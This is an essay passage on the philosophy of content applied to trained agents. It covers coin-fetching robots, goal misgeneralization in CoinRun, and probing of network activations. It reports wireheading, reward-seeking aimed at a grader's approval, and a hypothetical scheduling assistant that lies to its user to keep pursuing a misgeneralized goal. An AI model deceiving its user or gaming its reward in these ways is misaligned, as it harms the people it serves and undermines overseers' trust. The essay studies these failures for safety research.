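A false belief also requires a state in the network that represents a coin as touched, and the written 1 must have activated it. Without such a state, the robot can stop too soon but can't believe that it has succeeded. The original robot doesn't receive the register's reading, so if it wrote a 1 by accident, it would carry on towards the coin.

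These experiments assume that a robot with frozen weights still has desires. A follower of Dretske might object that a robot that no longer learns isn't receptive to a reinforcer, and so has no desires. But the robot would still find its way around crates to reach a coin after its last training run, so it seems implausible that its desires ended when training did.

### Normal conditions without a designer

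The engineer might say that the written 1 is abnormal because she designed the robot to get 1s by touching coins. We usually think about artifacts this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because somebody designed it for that. But a naturalistic theory of content can't appeal to the designer's intentions, any more than it could with Fodor's thermometer.

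Intentions also make no difference to what the robot does. Suppose a second engineer, who wants to study wireheading, trains an identical robot through the same runs and hopes it will write its own 1s. The two robots have the same weights and the same history, so they will behave the same way in the same circumstances. If G were about coins in one robot and 1s in the other, the difference in content would explain nothing about their behaviour.

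The training record provides a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's hopes. It contains no written 1s, so the first one was unusual. But if all the training corridors had bare floors, a coin on a carpet would be unusual too, and touching it would surely satisfy a desire for coins. So we also need to know which features of the training runs explain why they reinforced G. The bare floors don't, because a coin on a carpet would have closed the switch too. If the explanation ends with touching the coin, the written 1 lacks something that past successes had. If it extends to the register, the written 1 has everything the algorithm needed. We can therefore specify normal conditions without mentioning the designers, but those conditions count against the written 1 only if there is some other reason to deny that G is for the register.

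## Goals read off behaviour: interpretationist and deflationary accounts

Interpretationists ask which beliefs and goals would make the best sense of what the robot as a whole does, rather than starting from G, and they hold that the robot has those beliefs and goals. The view doesn't require a particular inner state for each belief, which makes it easy to apply to unfamiliar systems. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply it to language models.

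### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, which is mostly the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available.
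3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers those desires if those beliefs are true.

If this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, Dennett counts the system as "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy works on people and chess computers, and to some extent on clams. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centres of gravity, and notes that some critics of the comparison thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions, while others thought they were obviously real.

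Donald Davidson and David Lewis started from a similar problem, radical interpretation, which is to work out what a person believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may use every physical fact, including facts about the brain. Davidson also required charity, which means interpreting people as mostly right and reasonable, and Avramides (2025) stresses in *Charity Goes Deep* that he did not consider this optional. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, calls the usual classification of Lewis as an interpretationist a myth. For Lewis, beliefs and desires are inner states with typical causes and effects, and we assign contents to them much as we assign numbers to temperatures.

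The obvious interpretation of the robot is that it wants to touch coins and believes there is one at the end of the corridor. On this reading, when it rolls up to a bottle cap, it has mistaken the cap for a coin. Dennett says that attributing a false belief or a bizarre desire requires a special story, which here is simply that the cap looks like a coin.

### Trading a belief for a goal

Behaviour depends on beliefs and goals together, so an interpreter can change one and adjust the other to compensate. Suppose the original robot sometimes meets one of the metal plates that write a 1. Two interpretations then fit all its behaviour. The robot values a touched coin at 1 on the coin interpretation, and a 1 in the register at 1 on the register interpretation. Both interpretations subtract 0.1 for a trip.

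| What the camera shows | Coin interpretation: how probable the robot thinks a coin is | Register interpretation: how probable it thinks a 1 is if it goes there | Expected worth of going, on either | Does it go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Bottle cap | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Metal plate | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | No |

On the register interpretation, the robot ignores the plate because it falsely believes the plate is useless. Its weights are frozen and it has no access to the register, so it can never correct this belief. The two interpretations therefore predict the same acts in every corridor.

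Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argues that such trades are always available. He represents beliefs as probabilities of possible worlds, and desires as the values of those worlds. He then groups together worlds in which the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way. An interpretation's predictions depend only on each group's total probability and average value, so we can swap worlds within a group without changing any prediction.

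For example, one group might contain a world with a real coin and a world with a perfect hologram of one. A sensible interpretation gives the coin world 0.9 of the group's probability and a value of 1, and the hologram world 0.1 and a value of 0, so the average value is 0.9. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and values, the average is still 0.9, but the robot is now nearly sure that it is looking at a hologram, and it values reaching holograms.

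If an agent may be irrational, its behaviour can also fit opposite goals, because always choosing the best action for one goal produces the same behaviour as always choosing the worst action for the opposite goal. *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* reports a proof that nobody can deduce such an agent's goals from its behaviour without assumptions that go beyond observation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that this mattered in practice, because it would be ridiculous to say that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, was trying to lose and blundered into winning. The essay accepts this but attributes our knowledge of Kasparov's goal to context. If he were playing his young daughter for Monopoly money, he might well not be playing his best.

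### Simplicity, charity and natural properties

Lewis therefore added constraints on the contents themselves. He held that we should interpret people as having attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived their life. He also held that we should prefer contents that involve natural properties, meaning those that group things by real similarities. Someone who calls emeralds green probably doesn't believe that they are "grue", a philosopher's term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. And someone who wants a long life doesn't have the stranger desire to live long unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought that being natural was part of what made something a candidate for content, not a discovery about human psychology.

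These constraints rule out the interpretation that the robot wants coins on weekdays and bottle caps on Sundays. They help less in deciding whether it wants coins or a 1 in its register. Human institutions make coins a single category, while a 1 in a register is a simple physical state, so naturalness may even favour the register. Simplicity slightly favours the coin, since the register interpretation adds a false belief about plates. But Lewis's kind of charity allows for errors that a reasonable agent would make in the same position, and a robot that never encountered a plate in training had no reason to expect anything from one.

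Charity about desires is even harder to apply. Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, and a person's basic craving for a 1 in a memory location would be just as baffling. But the presumption against such desires rests on what people are like, and it is unclear why it should apply to a network trained on 1s. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that his statement of the problem had focused too much on the individual, because interpreting one person requires facts about others of the same kind. The robot's kind could be all robots trained in those corridors or all networks trained on reward, and the two groups might support different interpretations.

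### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success at $U$, it constructs the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. For a single choice among $n$ actions, it is

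$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\bigr] - \log\tfrac{1}{n} , \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]} ,$$

where $\beta$ represents how consistently the system pursues $U$.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best $\beta$ is log 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

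The same calculation applies to a robot that starts in the middle of its corridor and goes to the coin 90% of the time. In training, where the coin is always on the right, its score is 0.37 whether $U$ concerns the coin, the right-hand end or the register. If the coin is on the left in half of the test corridors and the robot still goes to it 90% of the time, the score for the coin stays at 0.37 but the score for the right-hand end falls to 0.

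To test the register, an engineer could disconnect the switch in half of the corridors and, at the end without the coin, put a plate that writes a 1 in the register. If the robot still goes to the coin 90% of the time, the score for the register also falls to 0. But the formula calculates expected utility from the real probabilities, as if the robot knew which end would produce a 1. The measure therefore rules out the register as the goal only by assuming that the robot's beliefs about the plates are true. The robot could instead want a 1 in the register and be wrong about which end produces it.

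MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an action affects a later outcome in the causal chain only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one, provided that the best-fitting utility function is used for each. So if touching the coin is the only way to get a 1, even a robot built to seek 1s will seem at least as directed at touching coins. Correlation favoured the image over the coin in much the same way. At the extreme, the measure can make any policy that isn't random look perfectly directed at its own actions, so the researchers warn against, for example, scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

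### What reward numbers mean

Doubling $U$ doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ restores the same predictions. This fits Abel and Ho's argument that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences over policies they express. They point out that some much less obvious changes to the rewards also preserve their meaning.

One such change is potential-based shaping, which rewards progress towards a goal and penalizes backsliding. It assigns a number $\Phi$ to each situation and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the robot touches the coin on its third move and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose also that $\Phi$ is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the situations before the three moves and 0 afterwards. The rewards change from 0, 0, 1 to 0.16, 0.14, 0.40. If the first reward counts in full, the return falls from 0.81 to 0.61. For a robot that never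 moves, the return falls from 0 to −0.2. Both returns fall by 0.2, so the preference for fetching the coin is unchanged.

The first set of rewards therefore doesn't show that the robot's goal is "a 1", because the second set expresses the same preference without containing a 1. A robot could still want a particular number in its register, but that goal would be about a piece of memory, and the preference the designer expressed isn't about the memory.

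Some preferences can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot's goal is to turn the same way at two junctions, and the second junction looks the same whichever way it turned at the first. The returns for left-left and right-right then add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, so the first two can't both be higher than the last two. An interpreter who considers only such rewards can't identify this goal from any amount of behaviour.

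### How much depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that every goal has more specific versions, and the observer chooses which to test. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want it now or later. In an experiment that illustrates the difficulty, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a small grid world and studied policies that were optimal for reaching it. The policies went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted the policies' behaviour better than the actual reward function did.

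Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the result depends on the causal model. If two mice compete for the cheese and each responds to the other, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the measure doesn't apply without further assumptions about their strategies. On their view, a score describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework.

MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a score measures the evidence from a chosen set of variables, and that a low score may only mean that someone left out the right variable. But the result isn't arbitrary just because it depends on a choice. Once an engineer has chosen the corridors and listed the coin, the right-hand end and the register, she can't choose which of them best predicts the robot's behaviour. The criticism does more damage to the claim that one of these descriptions is the robot's goal and the others are only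 useful approximations.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan takes a deflationary view in *How to think about mental content*. She holds that a computational theory of a mechanism specifies the mathematical function it computes, and that this description applies in any environment. For example, one part of the visual system computes a function of light intensities. Theorists call it an edge detector because sharp changes in brightness usually mark the edges of objects in our world. For Egan, "edge" belongs to a gloss that connects the computation with the ability the theorist wants to explain, and no natural relation makes "edge" the uniquely correct content.

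On this view, G computes a function from camera images to a number. An engineer explaining how the robot collects coins can say that G represents coins, and another repairing the camera can say that it represents a pattern in the image. They don't disagree, because they are explaining different things. There is no further answer to whether G is really about the coin or the register.

The same doubt has a practical version. An engineer deciding whether the original robot is safe to use needs to know what it will do, and the coin and register interpretations predict the same acts in every corridor. If two interpretations predict the same conduct in every circumstance, the choice between them makes no difference to safety.

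That conclusion is right, but "every circumstance" is a demanding condition. Interpretations that fit everything a system has done so far often predict different behaviour next, as the coin and right-hand-end interpretations did once the coin moved. Even the coin and register interpretations match only while the robot doesn't know where 1s come from. They would diverge for the variant that can learn this within a run, since only a robot that wanted 1s would then go to the plates. Circumstances also include further training, and two networks that give the same outputs for every input can still change differently when training resumes, because their weights differ.

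Past behaviour alone can't settle such cases. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests requiring an interpretation to predict behaviour in new situations, but notes that finding such an interpretation takes further assumptions about the system's internal workings. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that examining a language model's internals isn't enough either, and that researchers must observe its behaviour in many contexts. For example, they distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Both states can guide action, but acceptance varies with the practical stakes and belief should not.

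Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour, but in language models this equivalence is especially easy to break. A model whose goal is to write working programs and one whose goal is to get high scores behave alike only while both believe the grader is accurate, and a single sentence in a prompt could change that belief without changing the goals.

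## Goal misgeneralization: a mistaken goal or a mistaken belief?

A robot that wants coins and a robot that wants to reach the right-hand end behave the same way as long as the coin lies at that end. When researchers moved the coin in tests of trained networks, the networks often still went to where it used to be. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend, even though the reward was correct throughout training. If the reward had been wrong, as it was for the robot that learned to roll up to steel washers, the fault would be in the specification.

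### The moved coin and the bad guide

The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. When the researchers then put coins in random places, the character still dodged enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

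A character that runs the length of a level will hit some coins by accident, so the experiment needs a control. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

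Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had plenty of evidence that it was making mistakes. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. Correct visits earned a reward and wrong ones a penalty, and the network received its past reward as an input. In training, a guide that followed the correct order sometimes went ahead of the agent and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the guide and to remember the order after it had gone. The researchers then substituted a guide that always went to a wrong sphere, and the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. Over 100 test worlds with five spheres each, the agent did far worse than a policy that moved at random, which usually ends with a total of 0 or 1.

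The agent still steered around obstacles while it did this. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of skill rather than the pursuit of a different goal.

Later work has examined how much variety in training prevents the effect. Langosco and colleagues largely cured the CoinRun agent by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small share may not be enough. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and finds no cheese in the other mazes, earns on average

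$$1 - \alpha .$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01, this mouse earns an average of 0.99, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce it. In the experiments, ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead of in a corner, putting it elsewhere in 1% of the mazes was enough.

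The researchers also had a second program choose the mazes, favouring those where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible result. A corner-seeking mouse does as well as possible when the cheese is in the corner, so the program kept choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. This stopped the corner-seeking when such mazes made up 1% of those available, and some versions worked with even fewer.

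Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on objects they had never encountered. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with another object. Afterwards, each agent chose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second.

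### Three descriptions of the agent

The name "goal misgeneralization" suggests that the agent has the wrong goal. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the coin as its example, explains the effect as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons" from its training data, and that sounds more like a false belief. An agent that runs past the moved coin fits at least three descriptions:

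- Its goal is the coin, and it misrepresents where the coin is.
- Its goal is the right-hand end, and it gets what it wants.
- The state that steers it has no content fine enough to choose between the coin and the end.

| What happens | Wants the coin, has a false belief | Wants the right-hand end | No content that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin comes into view | It goes to the coin, if it recognizes it | It carries on | It follows whichever cue the network happens to respond to |
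| It passes the coin and reaches the empty end | It searches or turns back, if it has a memory | It stays at the end | It may do either, with no pattern across levels |
| It gets evidence of its error | It goes to the coin | It carries on, since it has made no error | The evidence matters only if it changes the cue |
| It trains a little with moved coins | It soon finds coins anywhere and loses interest in the end | It acquires a new goal, and may keep the old one | The state may acquire a content that it lacked |

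We would expect an agent that wants to reach the end of the level to run past a coin in view. Someone who thinks the agent wants the coin has to also assume that it didn't recognize the coin, or that it kept its belief about where coins are despite seeing one elsewhere. Failing to recognize the coin is plausible, because running to the end of the level was always enough in training, so the network never had to pick out a coin.

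The agent's failure to turn back is weaker evidence. Langosco and colleagues' network had no memory and received only the current image. If the coin was no longer in the image, the network couldn't represent it as lying further back, so even an agent that wanted coins couldn't have returned for it. Shah and colleagues' agent, whose network did have a memory, also ran to the end.

Every penalty gave the sphere-visiting agent evidence of its error. If it wanted to visit the spheres in the right order and had merely trusted the wrong guide, it should soon have stopped following. It kept following, which suggests that its goal was to follow the guide and counts against the idea that it was pursuing the reward it could see. But the guide was never wrong in training, so the network had no chance to learn that penalties can be a sign of an unreliable guide. Its trust in the guide may have been a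 belief that no evidence available to it could change.

Quick correction through further training isn't evidence that the agent had a false belief, because every case of "goal misgeneralization", as Shah and colleagues define it, is quick to correct. They apply the term only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Testing the corrected agent in a level with no coin would be more informative. If it still runs straight to the right-hand end, it has probably kept an old goal alongside the new one.

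Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences in this way. But the old object was absent during the second round of training, so nothing in that round would have contradicted an agent's belief that the object was worth reaching. Another agent, described in *CoinRun*, kept learning in the test levels without information about reward, and went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. This fits the idea that it already wanted the coin, since no new reward had given it a new goal. But it learned by a different method, so its behaviour doesn't settle what the standard agent wanted.

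### One state or two

Asking whether the goal or the belief is at fault assumes that the agent has both. A network that turns each image directly into a movement may have a single state that both represents the situation and directs action, like the honeybee's dance. In that case, the network may have no separate belief about where the coin is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Papineau's earlier view that content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett's view that such indeterminacy is harmless.

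A language model's pattern of behaviour can sometimes show whether it has a mistaken goal or a mistaken belief. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample conversations. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then worked out a sum. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It might have mistaken the 6 for an unknown, or it might have had the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Once they told it that 6 was 6, it answered 8 without asking about the 2. If it had mistaken numerals for unknowns, it should have asked about both, so the mistaken-goal description fits better.

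### How the theories choose between the coin and the end

Suppose an engineer puts a coin halfway along the original robot's corridor. The robot keeps rolling to the empty right-hand end, even if it touches the coin on the way. The theories disagree about what G, the state that steers the robot, is about.

| Theory | What G is about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation | Undecided in training, the end afterwards | In training, the coin and the end wall always appeared together. Now G goes with the wall. |
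| Fodor's dependence, applied to goals | The end | The robot goes to the end without a coin, but not to a coin away from the end. |
| Millikan | The coin | Going to the end succeeded only because there was a coin there. |
| Neander | The end, if the network never responded to coins | Training can't have selected a sensitivity that the network lacked. |
| Shea | The coin, or nothing | A match with coins would explain past success, but a state that is the same in every corridor doesn't match anything in particular. |
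| Buckner | The coin if the robot can still learn, otherwise nothing | Corrections would lead it to coins, but frozen weights prevent them. |
| Whyte's success semantics | A coin at the end | An empty end wouldn't reinforce the trip, and a coin on the way doesn't stop it. |
| Interpretationism | The end | This avoids attributing a false belief that survives the sight of a coin. |
| Egan | Either | Each description suits a different explanation, and there is no further fact. |

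So the robot has failed to get what it wanted according to Millikan's theory, but it may have succeeded according to Neander's, even though both theories rely on the same history. Moving the coin is like moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where swimming north no longer leads to less oxygen. In both cases, the system still follows the old cue after the conditions that made it useful have changed.

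A theory based on history has a basis for choosing between the coin and the right-hand end, even though the two were perfectly correlated in training, because only the coin closes the switch. If the engineer had removed the coin during training, the robot would have earned nothing by reaching the end. Fodor, writing about flies and dark specks, thought that perfect correlation leaves such a theory no basis for choosing.

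That identifies what caused the reward, but it doesn't single out what training selected G for. In every run, G brought the robot to the right-hand end and so to the coin. Reaching the end was the only way to get the coin, so training selected G for both effects, as evolution did with the frog's signal. Without runs in which the coin was somewhere else, the training record doesn't distinguish successful trips to the coin from successful trips to the end. A teleosemanticist needs a further rule, such as Millikan's or Neander's, to choose between them.

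Even a training history that separates cheese from corner may not settle which one the mouse's state is about. Suppose 5% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner, and the trained mouse still goes to the corner. It was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, wherever the cheese was. On Millikan's theory, this strengthens the case that the state is about cheese. Yet the mouse runs past cheese in plain view, and if its network never came to respond to cheese, Neander's theory still implies that the state is about the corner.

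### Whose standard makes it a mistake?

Langosco and colleagues call the reward function used in training the "intended objective" and the one the agent appears to optimize its "behavioral objective". The agent misgeneralizes if it acts capably but gets low reward by the intended objective, which is the designers' standard. Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal or to desire anything.

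Whether an agent's behavior counts as goal misgeneralization depends partly on what its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They write that this is goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same network would have generalized correctly. A case can be unclear even when the intended goal is settled because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, Langosco and colleagues don't formally define how low the reward must be for behavior to count.

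Their formal test for goal-directed behaviour also does not account for false beliefs. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing some goal and one in which it is following a fixed rule from observations to movements. The researchers constructed paths by hand in a small grid world. A path to the square where the goal used to be was about eight million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. But in this calculation a goal is just a square to reach. An agent that wanted the moved goal and believed it was still in its old place would take the same path and get the same score.

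*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the term. It argues that primates that invent condoms haven't misgeneralized a concept of reproductive fitness, because they were never pursuing that concept. One commenter replies that "mis" only expresses the programmer's standard, as when she says her software did the wrong thing. Another prefers "malgeneralization", because "misgeneralization" suggests that there is a naturally correct way to generalize.

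A theory of content needs a standard of correctness that belongs to the system. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one speaker points out that a false statement in Wikipedia misrepresents only through its readers, whereas a mind can be wrong "by its own lights". A commenter suggests a test based on prediction. When a cow at night triggers a system's horse state, the system is mistaken if it confidently predicts that a flashlight would reveal a horse.

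The CoinRun agent fails a test of this kind. It had a value estimate as well as a policy, and Langosco and colleagues examined that estimate on 950 images. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So at an empty end wall, the network was predicting a reward that wouldn't come, and that prediction is false whatever the designers intended.

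But this error doesn't explain where the agent went. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the network contained something like a false belief that reward lay at the wall, but its policy took the agent past it. If the agent had a goal, it was to keep moving right rather than to reach the right-hand end.

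### Do the two diagnoses need different remedies?

If the robot's goal is to get coins and it is wrong about where they are, a better camera or a memory might correct the mistake. If its goal is to reach the right-hand end, these improvements would only help it get there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue more generally that greater skill can make matters worse when the goal is wrong.

Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a woman called Alice. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call instead. If the assistant had only had a false belief about what she preferred, her request would have corrected it. But the assistant's goal is to book restaurants, so it tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

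*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* warns against treating every failure as a misunderstanding that a more intelligent system would outgrow. A system can learn exactly what people mean by "happiness" and still pursue something else. The essay distinguishes a system that pursues a distorted concept of happiness from one with several unrelated goals that happened to make people happy in training. It recommends correcting the concept in the first system and getting the second to care about a single concept. A commenter doubts that the distinction matters, because both systems have the wrong goal.

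In CoinRun, one remedy works whether the agent has a mistaken goal or a mistaken belief. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the training levels, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the test levels. This training would correct a false belief about where coins lie, and it would also penalize a goal of moving right. An engineer who can train the robot this way doesn't have to settle what G was about, but she has to anticipate which feature will correlate with the intended goal in training, and the reward has to be correct in the new cases.

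Adding such cases may not help if the unintended goal is the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model earns high reward in the new cases too if it correctly anticipates what its grader wants, so training has nothing to penalize. They contrast this with ordinary mistakes about a target, which further training usually reduces.

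Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several models that all fit the training record and asking a person whenever the models disagree. If the coin is at the left, a model that aims at coins would send the robot left and one that aims at the end would send it right, so the robot would stop and ask. This avoids having to choose a diagnosis, but a robot that may move only when every model agrees could spend much of its time waiting for an answer.

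## What probes and interventions on a network can show about its goal

An engineer can investigate whether the robot's network picks out coins at all by reading every activation and changing any of them, rather than guessing from where the robot goes. No biologist can do this with a frog. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding uses these two abilities to make claims about representation testable. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as components that different theories of content can share, not as a complete definition.

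### Reading a feature with a linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a feature off a network's activations. If the engineer had retrained the robot in corridors where the coin may lie at either end, she could use a probe to test whether a certain layer carries information about which end the coin is at.

1. She starts the robot in 2,000 corridors and records the layer's activations each time, as a list of numbers $h$.
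2. She labels each list "left" or "right", according to where the coin lay.
3. On 1,600 of the lists, she trains a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}} .$$

4. She tests the probe on the other 400.

If the layer had only three units, with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 and a constant $b$ of −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1, or 1. The probe would then give the right-hand end a probability of 0.73.

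Harding uses the fact that a probe's success guarantees a minimum of mutual information. If $Z$ is the label, $H(Z)$ the uncertainty about it and $L$ the probe's expected loss on new cases, then

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - L .$$

When both ends are equally likely, $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a loss of 0.25 bits means the layer carries at least 0.75 bits of information about where the coin is.

A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss a feature that the network encodes in a more complicated way. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers often take failure to mean that the feature is absent. A large, powerful probe, on the other hand, may compute a feature that the network does not. For example, it could find the coin from a layer that merely copied the camera image, even if the robot's network never did. Experimenters therefore keep their probes small and compare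 them with probes trained on the raw input.

A probe can also learn something that is only correlated with the intended feature. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. They may have learned to recognize simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. Similarly, if the coin had always been at the right-hand end, a probe for the coin would also have been a probe for the end wall. Even with the coin at either end, the engineer would have assigned the same labels if she had been labelling coin-like images instead of coins, so the probe decodes both.

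### Changing the activations

The engineer can also use the probe's weights to choose which way to push the activations. In the three-unit example, subtracting 0.286 times the weights from the activations brings the total to 0 and the probability to 0.5, so the probe favours neither end. Subtracting twice as much lowers the probability to 0.27, so the probe favours the left. The engineer makes one of these changes while the robot is running and watches the wheels. If a robot that was about to roll right rolls left after the larger change, the later layers were probably using the information.

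Harding adds that the intervention should leave other information roughly as it was, and that the output should change as expected. The engineer can check the first requirement with probes for other features, such as the position of a crate. To see how the output might change, suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and an experimenter removes the information that the subject is singular. If the model then gives "is" and "are" equal probabilities, it was using that information. If it switches from "is" to "was", the intervention has damaged something else. The experimenter can also compare the results with those of random changes of the same size.

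An edited state that sends the robot left could represent either a place or a movement. The engineer can test this by putting a crate in a wider corridor, so that the robot has to roll right around it before it can reach the left-hand end. If the edited robot takes this detour, the state represents a location and not just the command "roll left".

Experimenters can intervene on a network without a probe by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Chalmers describes how researchers used this method to find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and then altered the model so that it put the tower in Rome. The altered model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", so the edit had a narrower effect than a change in a person's belief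 would have.

### Correcting a mistake

Harding's test for misrepresentation uses cases where the system fails. The experimenter changes the activations so that probes decode the correct label. If the output then improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the input. In Harding's example, a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that representation to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

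Harding sets the standard for "improves" by choosing a task and a measure of success. When the question is what a system's goal is, that choice assumes part of the answer. Suppose an engineer examines the robot that learned to pass by aluminium coins because they were too light to close its switch. She finds a state decoded as "nothing worth reaching" when an aluminium coin is in view, changes it to "coin", and the robot rolls up to the coin. If success is measured by coins touched, the robot's behaviour has improved, so the original state was mistaken. But the robot gets no reward for the trip, so if success is measured by reward, the original state was correct.

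*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, on the grounds that whether a state is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Millière and Buckner require the capacity for error, but argue that probes and interventions alone can't establish it. A theory must first specify what the state is supposed to be about, usually from a history of selection, before a correction can test whether misrepresentation caused a particular failure.

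Each technique therefore tests a condition that matters to some theories more than others.

| Technique | What it tests | Where the condition matters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The state carries information about a feature | Dretske's early theory and best-correlation theories |
| Altering one cause of the state at a time | Which connection depends on which | Fodor |
| Altering the state and watching the output | Something downstream uses the state | Millikan's consumers, success semantics |
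| Correcting the state when the system fails | The error explains the failure | Shea |
| Probing copies of the network saved during training | When the state arose and what it then did | Dretske's account of recruitment, Neander |
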